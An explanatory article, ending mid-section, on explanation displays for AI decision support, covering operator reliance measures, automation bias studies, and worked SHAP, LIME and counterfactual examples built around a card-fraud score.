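# Explanation interfaces for AI decision support: what they show and whether operators use them

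## What an explanation is supposed to do for the person who decides

AI decision support is software that recommends a decision and leaves the final choice to a person, the operator. Banks use it to screen card payments, hospitals to read scans, and public agencies to choose which premises to inspect. Many of these systems also display reasons for the recommendation, known as explanations. An explanation may be a list of inputs with the amount each one contributed, a statement of what would have changed the result, a second possible reading of the case, or a paragraph of text. The usual argument for showing explanations is that a person who can see the reasons will decide better.

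Suppose a bank's fraud model scores a card payment 60 out of 100. The model recommends declining any payment that scores 50 or more, so this one is held while a fraud analyst decides. She could decline a genuine payment, so that a customer's card is refused at the till, or approve a fraudulent one, so that somebody loses the money. If she sees only the score and the recommendation, she has AI-only support. The value of an explanation is what it adds to that support.

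An explanation could improve the current decision by showing the analyst a fact she would have missed, such as that the payment came from a device the customer had never used. It could also expose a wrong recommendation. If the score rests mostly on the merchant being abroad, and the customer told the bank last week that he was travelling, she has grounds to approve the payment. Over some hundreds of payments, explanations could teach her which patterns go with fraud, so that she decides better even when the model is down. They could also help her justify her decision afterwards to the customer, her supervisor or a regulator, since some laws require reasons.

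A display can do one of these jobs well and another badly. A tidy reason for declining a payment looks as good in the complaint file whether the payment was fraudulent or genuine. A display that makes the analyst more likely to accept recommendations improves her decisions when the model is right and worsens them when it is wrong.

### From WHY commands to score displays

MYCIN, a medical expert system from the 1970s, had the same mixture of purposes. It advised physicians on infections by applying several hundred if-then rules that its builders had taken from specialists. According to the team's retrospective, *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. Edward Shortliffe, one of the builders, had added a RULE command that displayed the rule the program was considering, in the programming language LISP. The group realised that an English version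 would give a physician part of the justification for the question on the screen. Randall Davis later turned RULE into WHY and added another command, HOW.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a session in which the program asks whether the patient caught the infection in hospital and the physician types WHY. The program answers that this will help determine the category of the organism, then lists three laboratory findings it has already established and the rule that uses them. Under that rule, an infection from outside the hospital, combined with those findings, would be strong evidence (0.8 on the program's scale of certainty) for one family of bacteria. Typing WHY again moves one step up the chain of reasoning, to the identity of the organism. Typing HOW moves down, to the grounds for a particular finding, which in one case are an answer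 the physician typed earlier.

Unlike most later explanations, these showed the rule the program was applying, so they had high faithfulness, meaning that they accurately described what the system computed. The team still found them inadequate. MYCIN did not contain the reasons why a rule's conclusion followed from its conditions, so a reader who did not already know the medicine could follow the chain of rules but could not judge it. A present-day fraud model typically has no such rules to show. It combines its inputs through weights learned from past payments, so a separate calculation has to produce the reasons, and that calculation relies on its own assumptions and can introduce its own errors.

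The MYCIN team gave five reasons for wanting explanations: understanding, debugging, education, acceptance and persuasion. They argued that physicians are morally and legally responsible for acting on advice, so they must understand it and sometimes need to be persuaded of it. When the team later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable consultation system. But acceptance and persuasion differ from the other three aims because an explanation can achieve them even when the advice is bad. In *Using Explanation Facilities in Healthcare Expert Systems* (2008), Darlington still counted it as an advantage that users given explanations were more likely to follow a system's recommendations, though whether that is a benefit depends on which recommendations they follow.

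### Reliance and its errors

Research on this question now starts from reliance, meaning what the operator does with a recommendation, regardless of how she feels about the system. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) distinguish reliance from trust because people may follow advice they distrust to save time, or reject particular advice from a system they generally trust. They trace the two basic errors, misuse and disuse of automation, to a 1997 typology by Parasuraman and Riley.

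Overreliance is accepting a recommendation that is wrong. If the payment that scored 60 is genuine and the analyst declines it, she has overrelied. Underreliance is rejecting a recommendation that is right, as she would if she approved the payment and it was fraudulent. Appropriate reliance is following right recommendations and overriding wrong ones. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives this as a common definition and adds that attempts to achieve it through explanations had mostly failed.

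Automation bias is the tendency to defer to a machine's output and stop looking for evidence against it. It is only one cause of overreliance, since an analyst can also search the file carefully, find nothing, and still accept a wrong recommendation. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026), a study of pathologists, distinguishes two kinds of error that automation bias leads to. These are errors of commission, in which the operator adopts a wrong output, and errors of omission, in which the operator overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. For example, a fraudulent payment may score 30 and go unflagged, so nobody reviews it. Explanations of flagged payments cannot prevent such omissions.

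### Measuring how far advice moves people

Where the judgement is a number, the common measure is the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the analyst puts the risk at 30 before seeing the model's score. The screen then shows 60, and she settles on 45. The weight of advice is 15/30, or 0.5, because she moved half way towards the model's score. A value of 0 means that she ignored the advice, and a value of 1 means that she adopted it in full. The value is negative if she moves away from the advice and undefined if her first estimate already matched it. In the research that Rosbach and colleagues review, people typically moved about 30% of the way towards advice, while general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI moved about 54%. The formula doesn't take into account whether the payment was actually fraudulent,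 so it gives 0.5 whether the analyst's move towards 60 made her estimate better or worse.

For yes/no decisions, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two rates that take the correct answer into account. Both require the operator to commit to a first judgement before seeing the advice.

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = cases where the operator was wrong at first, got right advice and took it / all cases where she was wrong at first and got right advice

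Relative self-reliance (RSR) = cases where the operator was right at first, got wrong advice and kept her judgement / all cases where she was right at first and got wrong advice

If the analyst's first instinct was to approve the payment and the model recommends declining it, four things can happen:

| The payment is | Her final decision | Outcome | Effect on the rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent | Decline | She takes correct advice | Raises RAIR |
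| Fraudulent | Approve | Underreliance | Lowers RAIR |
| Genuine | Approve | She keeps a correct judgement | Raises RSR |
| Genuine | Decline | Overreliance | Lowers RSR |

The narrower definition of overreliance excludes cases where the analyst and the model agree from the start, because agreement doesn't show whether she relied on the model or on her own judgment. The plain definition also counts cases where the operator was already wrong and the AI agreed. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten used the plain definition and ten used the narrower one. Overreliance rates from two studies may therefore count different events.

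Schemmer and colleagues measured the rates in 199 online participants who had to tell fake hotel reviews from real ones. The researchers picked the reviews so that half of the AI's advice was wrong. One group saw only the advice, and the other also saw the review with the words that had most influenced the model highlighted. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it. RSR was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it, but this difference was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the explanation had reduced underreliance without simply making people follow the AI's advice more often. That may be right, but each figure has a standard error of about three percentage points, so the experiment could not rule out a modest loss of self-reliance.

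### Accuracy can rise while people catch fewer errors

A short sum connects reliance with the figure that organisations usually watch, the share of final decisions that are correct. Let *a* be the share of cases in which the AI is right, *f* the share of its right recommendations that operators follow, and *o* the share of its wrong recommendations that they override. In a yes/no decision, overriding a wrong recommendation always produces the right answer, so

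accuracy = a·f + (1 − a)·o

Unlike RAIR and RSR, *f* and *o* cover all cases, including those where the operator agreed with the AI from the start, and an evaluator can measure them without asking for a first judgement.

Suppose a bank's fraud model is right about 85% of the payments that reach its analysts. The analysts follow 95% of the model's right recommendations and override 30% of its wrong ones, so their accuracy is 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.15 × 0.30, or 85.25%. The bank then adds an explanation to the screen. The analysts find it convincing and now follow 99% of the right recommendations but override only 10% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 0.85 × 0.99 + 0.15 × 0.10, or 85.65%. The bank can truthfully report an improvement, although its analysts now catch a third as many of the model's errors.

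In 10,000 payments, the change leads to 340 fewer needless overrides but 300 more accepted wrong recommendations. That is a net gain of 40 correct decisions, but this count weights all errors equally. If an accepted wrong recommendation costs on average 15% more than a needless override, the change leaves the bank worse off.

Analysts who accepted every recommendation without reading it would score 85%, a quarter of a point below the analysts who caught 30% of the errors, so overall accuracy barely distinguishes the two groups. The formula also shows that analysts improve on the model's overall accuracy only if *o* is greater than a(1 − f)/(1 − a). With *a* at 0.85 and *f* at 0.95, that threshold is 28.3%, which the analysts in the example exceed by less than two points.

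Experiments have found the same trade-off, in which people who are shown more reject fewer of the AI's right recommendations but accept more of its wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), 240 people with experience of buying used cars each judged whether the asking prices in 16 listings were reasonable or too high, with help from an AI that was right about 75% of them. Participants who saw only a recommendation followed 67.8% of the right ones and overrode 43.8% of the wrong ones, and their judgments were 61.8% accurate. The richest display added separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the technical data, with a written explanation for every verdict. Participants who saw it followed 77.4% of the right recommendations and overrode 35.4% of the wrong ones, and their accuracy was 66.9%.

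People in the experiment decided better mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right. The gap between how often they followed right advice and how often they followed wrong advice is a fair test of whether they could tell the two apart. It barely changed, from 11.6 percentage points with the bare recommendation to 12.8 with the richest display. The fall in overriding across the four displays was also too small for the experiment to establish firmly. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) re-examines an earlier experiment with law-school admission questions, in which explanations similarly improved decisions when the AI was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

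If the car buyers had accepted every AI recommendation, they would have been 75% accurate, more than any group achieved. This finding is awkward for anyone who wants explanations to encourage scrutiny, because the buyers would have done better without any. It may not hold for a fraud analyst, who may know things about a customer that the model does not.

### Wrong advice in front of experts

Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 professionals, nearly all of them pathologists and more than half with over 15 years of experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they repeated the task on the same images with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was a working model, very accurate on about half of the images and far off on many of the others. In each round, participants did half of the images against a ten-second countdown.

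To count cases of automation bias, the researchers treated an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% tumour cells as the true value. One common method of DNA sequencing requires at least that percentage. In 67 of the 560 aided assessments, the participant switched to the AI's side of this threshold. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these assessments. In the other 38, the participant had been right two weeks earlier but gave a wrong estimate after following the AI.

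The study's automation bias rate of 7% is those 38 cases as a share of all 560 aided assessments, including the many in which the AI was right or the participant's first judgement was wrong. A comparison with RSR would need the rate among only those cases in which the participant was right at first and the AI then gave wrong advice, and that rate must be higher.

The AI reduced the mean error in the estimated percentages from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without the countdown and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But at the cutoff that matters for the sequencing test, following the AI turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. There were 19 overturned judgements both with and without time pressure, but the estimates in those cases strayed further under time pressure, by an average of 27.8 points compared with 19.4 without it.

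The 38 cases probably overstate the AI's influence somewhat. Estimates of tumour content vary a good deal, and some participants would have changed a correct estimate to a wrong one on a second look two weeks later even without the AI. The study had no group that repeated the images unaided, so there is no way to tell how many. The count also doesn't show whether the pathologists had stopped looking for contrary evidence or had looked and still got it wrong. Participants also saw explanations with every AI estimate, in the form of reference examples and a picture of the cells the AI had detected. These explanations may have caused some of the 38 errors or prevented others, but the study wasn't designed to test this.

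### Why a test needs three arms

To separate the effect of the AI's recommendation from that of its explanation, an evaluation has to compare three groups working on the same cases: operators without AI, operators who see only the recommendation, and operators who see both the recommendation and the explanation. The difference between the first two groups is the effect of the recommendation, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the explanation.

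If the bank left out the group that sees the model's score without an explanation, it might find that unaided analysts decide 80% of payments correctly and analysts with the score and explanation 86%, and credit the explanation with the six-point gain. But analysts with the score alone might also have reached 86%. A meta-analysis that Mishra and colleagues cite found that AI assistance improved decisions and that explanations added nothing further on average.

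The unaided arm also matters because an override rate means little until we know how people would have done on the same cases alone. Suppose analysts who see the model's recommendations override 30% of its errors. If unaided analysts would have got 60% of those payments right, seeing the recommendations has halved the share they get right. If unaided analysts would have got 25% right, seeing the recommendations has done no harm on those payments and may have alerted them to something. The car-price experiment had no unaided group, so its results don't show which of these cases its participants resembled.

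Many researchers avoid running a separate unaided arm by asking each participant for a first judgement and using that instead. Twenty of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis worked in two or more steps of this kind. The method is efficient, and RAIR and RSR depend on it, but committing to an answer makes people think about the case before they see the advice, which may change how they treat the advice. A fraud analyst whose screen shows the score as soon as the payment opens makes no such commitment. In the same review, 20 of the 22 experiments used lay people, often on tasks far from anything they knew about. The bank would learn more by testing its own analysts in all three arms, on past payments whose outcomes it already knows, and reporting separately the right recommendations they followed and the wrong ones they overrode.

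## Splitting a score into the contribution of each input

A score decomposition shows how much of a model's score is credited to each input. A fraud analyst usually sees it as a bar chart with a bar for each input, such as the age of the account or a mismatch between the billing and delivery addresses. The bars follow from simple addition for some models, but for others, including most fraud models, they depend on choices that the chart rarely shows.

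### Models that decompose exactly

The simplest case is a points scorecard. Suppose a bank starts every payment at 10 points and adds 10 if the addresses differ, 15 if the account is new and 5 if the amount is high. A payment with all three features scores 40, and anyone can see where each point came from. This explanation is perfectly faithful because it is the same calculation that produced the score.

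A linear model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its decomposition needs a baseline, which is the reference case or population against which contributions are measured. Suppose every pound adds 0.02 points to the score. A £500 payment then owes 10 points to its amount if the baseline is a payment of nothing, but only 8.4 if the baseline is an average payment of £80. In general,

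contribution of an input = its weight × (its value − its baseline value)

An additive model replaces the fixed weight with a curve for each input, so risk can climb steeply up to £200 and then level off. It still adds the contributions together, and an analyst can read each one off its curve.

### Sharing out an interaction

The model that scored the card payment 60 does not add up in this way. Suppose it uses three facts about the payment: the addresses differ (A), the account is new (N) and the amount is high (V). It gives these scores to the possible combinations:

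| Facts present | None | A | N | V | A, N | A, V | N, V | A, N, V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 10 | 20 | 25 | 15 | 55 | 25 | 30 | 60 |

The starting score is 10. On their own, A adds 10 points, N adds 15 and V adds 5, which would make 40. The payment scores 60 because A and N together add 20 points more than they add separately. Neither input accounts for those 20 points alone, so a chart with one bar per input needs a rule for dividing them among the bars.

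The usual rule comes from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among players when each player's value depends on who else is playing. Applied to a score, the method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the score changes when each input is added. An input's Shapley value is the average of these changes over all the orders.

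| Order of arrival | A adds | N adds | V adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, N, V | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| A, V, N | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| N, A, V | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| N, V, A | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| V, A, N | 10 | 35 | 5 |
| V, N, A | 30 | 15 | 5 |
| Average | 20 | 25 | 5 |

The averages add up to 50, the difference between the baseline of 10 and the score of 60. A contributes 10 points when it is added before N and 30 when it is added after, and each happens in half of the orders. The rule therefore splits the 20 points that require both A and N equally between them.

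For a model with M inputs, the formula is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

φᵢ is the contribution of input i, and the sum runs over every set S of inputs that leaves i out. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the score when only those inputs are present. The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S arrive before i. For A, that share is 1/3 when nothing has arrived before it, 1/6 when only N has, 1/6 when only V has, and 1/3 when both have. A's contribution is therefore 10/3 + 30/6 + 10/6 + 30/3, or 20.

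### From the formula to the screen

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built this rule into SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), a method for machine-learning models. Most models cannot run with an input missing, and the number of input combinations doubles with each added input, so a model with 23 inputs has more than eight million. The method had to work around both problems.

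SHAP treats a missing input as unknown and averages the model's output over values it might have had. The general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, works like this:

1. The developer chooses a background, a sample of cases that will supply values for the missing inputs.
2. The software draws combinations of inputs to keep.
3. For each combination, it copies the payment, keeps the chosen inputs and overwrites the others with values from a background case. It runs the model on the copy, repeats this for every background case and averages the scores.
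4. It fits a linear equation that predicts these averages from which inputs it kept. The coefficients of the equation are the bars.

Lundberg and Lee worked out the weight each combination needs in the last step for the coefficients to equal Shapley values. Combinations that keep very few inputs or nearly all of them get the most weight. With 12 inputs, a combination that keeps one input gets 252 times the weight of a combination that keeps six. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) used 1,500 combinations and 40 background cases for a 12-input model, which requires 60,000 model runs for one chart.

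SHAP can be too slow for live payments. In *Explainable Machine Learning for Fraud Detection*, Psychoula, Gutmann and colleagues (2021) needed two minutes to explain one card transaction with SHAP, using 600 background transactions. Their model was gradient-boosted, meaning that it adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree sorts a case by a series of questions and outputs the value at the end of the branch the case reaches.

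*Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) presents TreeSHAP, a method designed for such models that avoids the sampling. Where a tree splits on an input that is present, the calculation follows the branch that matches the payment's value. If the input is missing, it follows both branches and weights each by the share of training cases that took it. TreeSHAP keeps track of all the combinations of present and missing inputs in a single pass, and in 2018 it could explain a model with 1,000 trees and 100 inputs in 0.08 seconds.

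TreeSHAP can also report interactions separately. For the card payment, it would show 10 for A, 15 for N, 5 for V and 20 for the interaction between A and N. The analyst learns more about the model from these four values than from the three bars, but a model with 23 inputs has 253 pairs to display.

LIME, which is slightly older than SHAP, fits a simple equation that imitates the model near the case in question. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the method. The software makes thousands of altered copies of the case, for example by deleting random words from a text, and runs the model on each. Copies that resemble the original count for more. The software then picks a limited number of inputs and fits a linear equation to the scores using only those inputs. The weights in that equation are the explanation.

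The card payment has only eight possible versions, so LIME's calculation is easy to follow. If all eight count equally, the best-fitting equation is 5 + 20A + 25N + 5V. These weights happen to match the Shapley values, but the equation gives the payment a score of 55, while the model gave it 60. If almost nothing counts except the payment itself and the versions that differ from it in one fact, the weights become 30, 35 and 5. The weight for the addresses can therefore be 20 or 30, depending on a setting that controls how much less a version counts as it differs more from the payment. Lundberg and Lee objected that LIME's developers had chosen such settings by rule of thumb, so the contributions need not add up to the score.

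In *A Global and Local SHAP-Driven Interpretable Framework for Early Hospital Admission Prediction*, Brown, Marostica and colleagues (2026) trained an emergency department model on 620,729 visits to three Mayo Clinic hospitals. It predicts whether a patient will be admitted from 23 inputs, all available when the patient arrives. For individual patients, they drew waterfall plots, which stack the bars from the model's average prediction to the patient's own, and force plots, which lay the bars end to end along a line. A waterfall plot for the card payment would start at 10, rise by 25 for the new account, 20 for the addresses and 5 for the amount, and end at 60.

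### The same payment against another baseline

Suppose the bank decides that analysts should compare this payment with others from new accounts. The baseline becomes 25, the model's score for a payment from a new account with nothing else suspicious about it. Differing addresses add 30 points, whether or not the amount is high, and the high amount adds 5, so the total is still 60. But the chart no longer shows the account's age, because the baseline payment also comes from a new account.

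The model and the payment are the same in both charts. The first chart shows why the payment scored higher than an ordinary payment, and the second shows why it scored higher than an ordinary payment from a new account. Both are correct, but an analyst with the first chart will probably start with the account, and an analyst with the second will probably start with the addresses. Analysts need to know what the payment is being compared with, and the screen could show this in one line.

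Psychoula and colleagues explained the same transaction twice with SHAP, first against a background of genuine transactions and then against fraudulent ones. The explanations stayed fairly consistent for simple models, such as logistic regression and a single decision tree, but changed more for neural networks and models that combine many trees. The researchers also pointed out that fraud detection has no natural reference point. The comparison used only one transaction, so it shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

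The way a bank prepares its data can also change the bars. Patel trained a model on US census data to predict who earned more than $50,000, then replaced people's exact ages with the midpoints of age groups without changing the model. Across six ways of grouping ages, SHAP's contribution for age typically moved 2.4 to 59 times as far as it did when Patel reran the calculation with new random draws. Yet the predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of the 120 people in the test.

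Part of that movement is legitimate, because grouping the ages changes the model's input and can shift its probabilities without changing the predicted class. The ranking of the inputs also barely changed, so an analyst who used the chart only to see which inputs mattered most would have been little affected. But an analyst who read the length of the age bar as a fact about the customer would have been misled.

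In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude from a survey of these methods that all of them rely on such assumptions. They propose a ten-item checklist so that studies state their assumptions along with their results.

### Traps in reading the bars

Kernel SHAP mixes values from different cases, which can create impossible combinations when inputs are correlated. For example, it may pair an account opened yesterday with five years of purchases. The training data contained no such customer, so the model's score may be erratic, and that score affects the bars shown for a real payment.

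The alternative is to fill in only values that are plausible given the inputs already present. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the two approaches are sure to agree only when the inputs are independent. Suppose a model starts at 10 and adds 20 if the addresses differ. It ignores whether the delivery country differs, but in the bank's data the two differences always occur together, in half of payments. The average score is 20, and a payment with both differences scores 30, which leaves 10 points to explain. Mixing values from different cases credits all 10 to the addresses, while using only plausible values credits 5 to each input, because knowing the country is enough to predict the score. With the second method, an analyst could spend time on an input that the model ignores.

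Correlated inputs also seem to make explanations less faithful in practice. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) measured faithfulness with a rank correlation, on which random attributions score about 0. SHAP scored 0.63 and LIME 0.71 on house prices, but they scored only 0.29 and 0.31 on wine quality, where the inputs are 11 correlated chemical measurements. The datasets differ in other ways too, so the correlated inputs may not account for the whole drop.

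The units of the bars can also confuse analysts. Many models calculate in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), and then convert the result into a probability p. A bar of +1 in log-odds represents a rise from 50% to 73%, but only from 2% to about 5%, so an analyst who reads the bars as percentage points will misjudge them. The choice of scale may matter less for faithfulness. *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) compared Shapley-based attributions on the two scales for six models. Each version did slightly better on its own scale, but the differences were not statistically significant.

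Charts often show only the largest contributions. Suppose a payment starts from a baseline of 10, the three largest inputs together add 30 points, and 21 others add just under one point each. The payment scores 60, but the bars the analyst sees only bring it to 40. The inputs missing from her chart pushed the score past the bank's threshold of 50. A single bar for all the remaining inputs would at least show her how much is missing.

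An input can raise a score without causing the outcome being predicted, although its contribution is also easily mistaken for a cause. Differing addresses raise the score because they were associated with fraud in past payments, but they don't make a payment fraudulent, and the customer may be sending a present. In Brown and colleagues' model, the most influential input was the urgency level assigned on arrival. Assigning a patient a less urgent level would lower the predicted chance of admission without making the patient any healthier. If the addresses matched, the payment's score would fall by 30 points, even though the bar for differing addresses shows 20.

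### Heatmaps

A heatmap applies the same idea to an image. Its colours show how much each pixel contributed to a result such as a diagnosis of pneumonia. LIME groups neighbouring pixels into patches, greys out random selections of patches and fits its equation to the resulting scores.

Another method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image, often completely black, and gradually turns it into the real one, measuring how strongly the score responds to each pixel along the way. A pixel's contribution is the score's average response to it multiplied by the pixel's total change in brightness. The contributions add up to the difference in score between the two images. With a black baseline, a pixel that is black in the real image doesn't change, so its contribution is zero, even if the diagnosis depended on that area being dark.

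A heatmap marks part of an image, but the doctor still has to work out what the model found there. Some patterns aren't located in any particular part of the image. Ribeiro and colleagues gave the example of a model that classifies photographs as retro because of their sepia tint, which no patch of the picture can explain.

*Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model Method Pair* (2026) describes a 2022 benchmark on chest X-rays in which all seven heatmap methods did significantly worse than radiologists. This could be because the heatmaps misrepresented the model, or because they accurately showed that the model used the wrong part of the image.

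### Limits on faithfulness

Different methods often give different explanations of the same prediction. In interviews for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84% of the data scientists said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work. When Psychoula and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP on fraud models, the two methods picked out similar inputs but ranked them differently.

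Two methods can give different contributions for the same input and both be correct, because they may measure different things. SHAP measures how far an input moved the score from a baseline, while LIME with a narrow setting measures how the score responds to small changes. For the card payment, SHAP correctly gives 20 points for the addresses and LIME correctly gives 30. Both appear on the screen as a bar labelled "addresses differ", so an operator can't tell from the label which measurement is shown.

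LIME can also give different explanations for the same case, because it relies on random samples. In Patel's test, it was between 2.5 and 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP from one run to the next. An analyst who reopened a case might find that the bars had changed.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a more basic limit on what contributions reveal about sensitivity, meaning how far the model's output moves when an input changes. The theorem covers methods, including SHAP and integrated gradients, in which the contributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline average, and each input's contribution depends on that input alone when the model has no interactions. If the model is flexible enough, a user of such a method cannot rely on a contribution to tell whether raising the input would raise or lower the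 score, and in the worst case would do no better than guessing.

To see why, suppose a model scores payments on amount alone and its average score is 10. The score rises to 50 at £600 and then falls, because few past frauds were larger. A £900 payment scores 40, so its amount gets a contribution of +30. That is the correct distance from the average, but a slightly larger payment would score lower. Another model with the same average could also give this payment 40 while its score was still rising at £900, and the two models' charts would be identical.

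The theorem sets a severe test because it requires a rule to work for every model in a flexible class, and it does not apply to linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also trained neural networks on five tabular datasets and three image datasets. They used the attributions to guess which way the output would move and whether it would move much. SHAP and integrated gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simpler methods that look only at small changes sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did much better on the images.

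They advise defining the question and then answering it directly by running the model many times. If the analyst wants to know how a different amount would affect the score, the software can change the amount and rerun the model. This takes more computing when there are many inputs. For ten inputs, and with an assumption about how abruptly the score can change, they calculated that about 20,000 runs would detect a small effect more than 90% of the time.

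Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, asked what the explanation of one case reveals about the model's predictions for others. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions that the score alone allows. SHAP explanations are informative in this sense for shallow decision trees but not for trees of unlimited depth. An analyst can therefore draw firm conclusions about other payments from one chart, or even several, only if she also knows that the model is fairly simple.

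*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP values for 116 features inside a language model with the measured effects of altering those features. SHAP's ranking of importance matched the effects weakly, with correlations of 0.26 and 0.28 in two set-ups, and SHAP did not reliably indicate the direction of the effects. The weights of a linear model predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41. This fits the result of Bilodeau and colleagues, although features inside a language model are very different from the inputs of a fraud model.

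Developers can also make these explanations misleading on purpose. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a developer can build a model that discriminates by race while its LIME and SHAP explanations point to harmless inputs. A chart from a model's owner that shows no sign of discrimination is therefore weak evidence that the model is fair.

### What the methods do well

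One argument for Shapley values is Lundberg and Lee's proof that no other way of dividing the score has all three of the following properties. First, the contributions and the baseline add up to the score. Second, a missing input gets a contribution of zero. Third, if the model changes so that an input matters more, whatever the other inputs are, its contribution does not fall.

Lundberg and colleagues showed in 2018 that an existing method for decision trees lacked the last of these properties. The method considered inputs only in the order in which the tree tested them. In one example, it gave a cough less credit than a fever, although the cough had the larger effect on the predicted risk.

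They also asked 34 people how they would divide a 60-point rise in risk that occurred only when a patient had both symptoms. The most popular answer was an equal split, which is also the split SHAP produces. But the three properties apply only after somebody has chosen a baseline and decided how to treat missing inputs. The chart that starts from 10 and the chart that starts from 25 both have all three properties.

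The better practical evidence comes from developers looking for faults. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a poor model to tell wolves from huskies, using pictures in which every wolf stood in snow, so the model in effect learned to detect snow. They showed ten of its predictions, two of them wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model at first, and 12 mentioned snow as a possible clue. After the students saw LIME's heatmaps, three trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow. The study had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without heatmaps, but the change was large and the heatmaps clearly highlighted the snow.

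In another of their 2016 experiments, people without machine-learning training compared explanations from two text classifiers. The first scored 94.0% on the standard test but 57.3% on new web pages, while the second scored 88.6% and 69.0%. The explanations showed that the first classifier relied on clues such as email headers, which accounted for its higher test score. Most participants picked the second classifier, which they would have rejected if they had gone by the test scores.

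An imperfect explanation is more useful to developers than to an analyst. Developers can look at many cases, form a suspicion and test it, for instance by running the model on photos of wolves without snow, so a misleading chart wastes some of their time. The fraud analyst has one payment in front of her and usually no way to test what the chart suggests. Günther and colleagues likewise think their negative result matters less for debugging than for legal or safety-critical uses.

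### How heart specialists read the charts

In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 15 German professionals who treat heart patients, most of them cardiologists. Each looked at a prototype that estimated a patient's risk of worsening heart failure from seven laboratory values. They saw the same case explained with a SHAP bar chart, a table of changes that would lower the risk, and a short if-then rule. Twelve ranked the SHAP chart first. They liked the bars and colours, and eight mentioned the quick overview.

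Participants did not need to know what the chart measured to like it. Although all 15 had received a short introduction to each display, seven were unclear about some part of the chart, such as the units or the meaning of the values. A cardiologist with 25 years of experience told the interviewers, "I have to admit, I don't know what a SHAP value is." The researchers report that a brief clarification was enough and that most participants then found the chart intuitive. They concluded that clinicians need practical guidance more than technical training.

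Ten participants remarked that the chart agreed with their own clinical judgement. One said they would have expected the same blood marker to rank highest. Such agreement is reassuring, but a wrong prediction can also come with familiar-looking reasons. The interviews included only one case, and the researchers did not test whether the chart helped anyone spot an error.

Some participants also read more into the chart than it shows. When asked what they could learn from it about the prediction's reliability, nine of the 15 responded positively. SHAP bars don't show how often a model is right, although a large bar for an irrelevant input can be a warning sign.

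One cardiologist would have used the chart to help decide on doses of medication and to look into possible anaemia. But the bar for haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, shows only how the model used a laboratory value, so a doctor can't tell from it what raising that value would do to the patient. Another cardiologist was concerned that the table of changes might likewise prompt somebody to give a transfusion the patient did not need.

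## Showing what would change the recommendation

The table that worried the cardiologist listed changes to a patient's laboratory values that would lower the predicted risk. It was a counterfactual explanation, which describes a change to the inputs that would change the model's recommendation. For the card payment that scored 60, an example is "If the billing and delivery addresses had matched, the score would have been 30 and the model would have recommended approving the payment."

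Sensitivity analysis is the broader practice of changing inputs and measuring how far the output moves, whether or not the recommendation changes. Here are the results when the software reverses one fact about the payment at a time:

| Change | New score | Fall in score | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The addresses match | 30 | 30 | Approve |
| The account is old | 25 | 35 | Approve |
| The amount is low | 55 | 5 | Decline |

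The recommendation would change if the addresses matched or the account were old, but not if the amount were low. The screen can show this last point too: "Even if the amount had been low, the model would have recommended declining." Psychologists call such a statement a semifactual. It saves the analyst from spending time on the amount.

The model itself produces all these scores, so anyone can check them by running it again. In *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (2019), Mothilal, Sharma and Tan cite this as an advantage of counterfactuals over methods such as LIME, which approximate the model with a simpler one.

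### Why the address is worth 20 points or 30

The SHAP chart credited 20 points to the differing addresses because the Shapley value averages their effect with and without a new account. But this payment comes from a new account, so changing only the addresses to match would remove 30 points.

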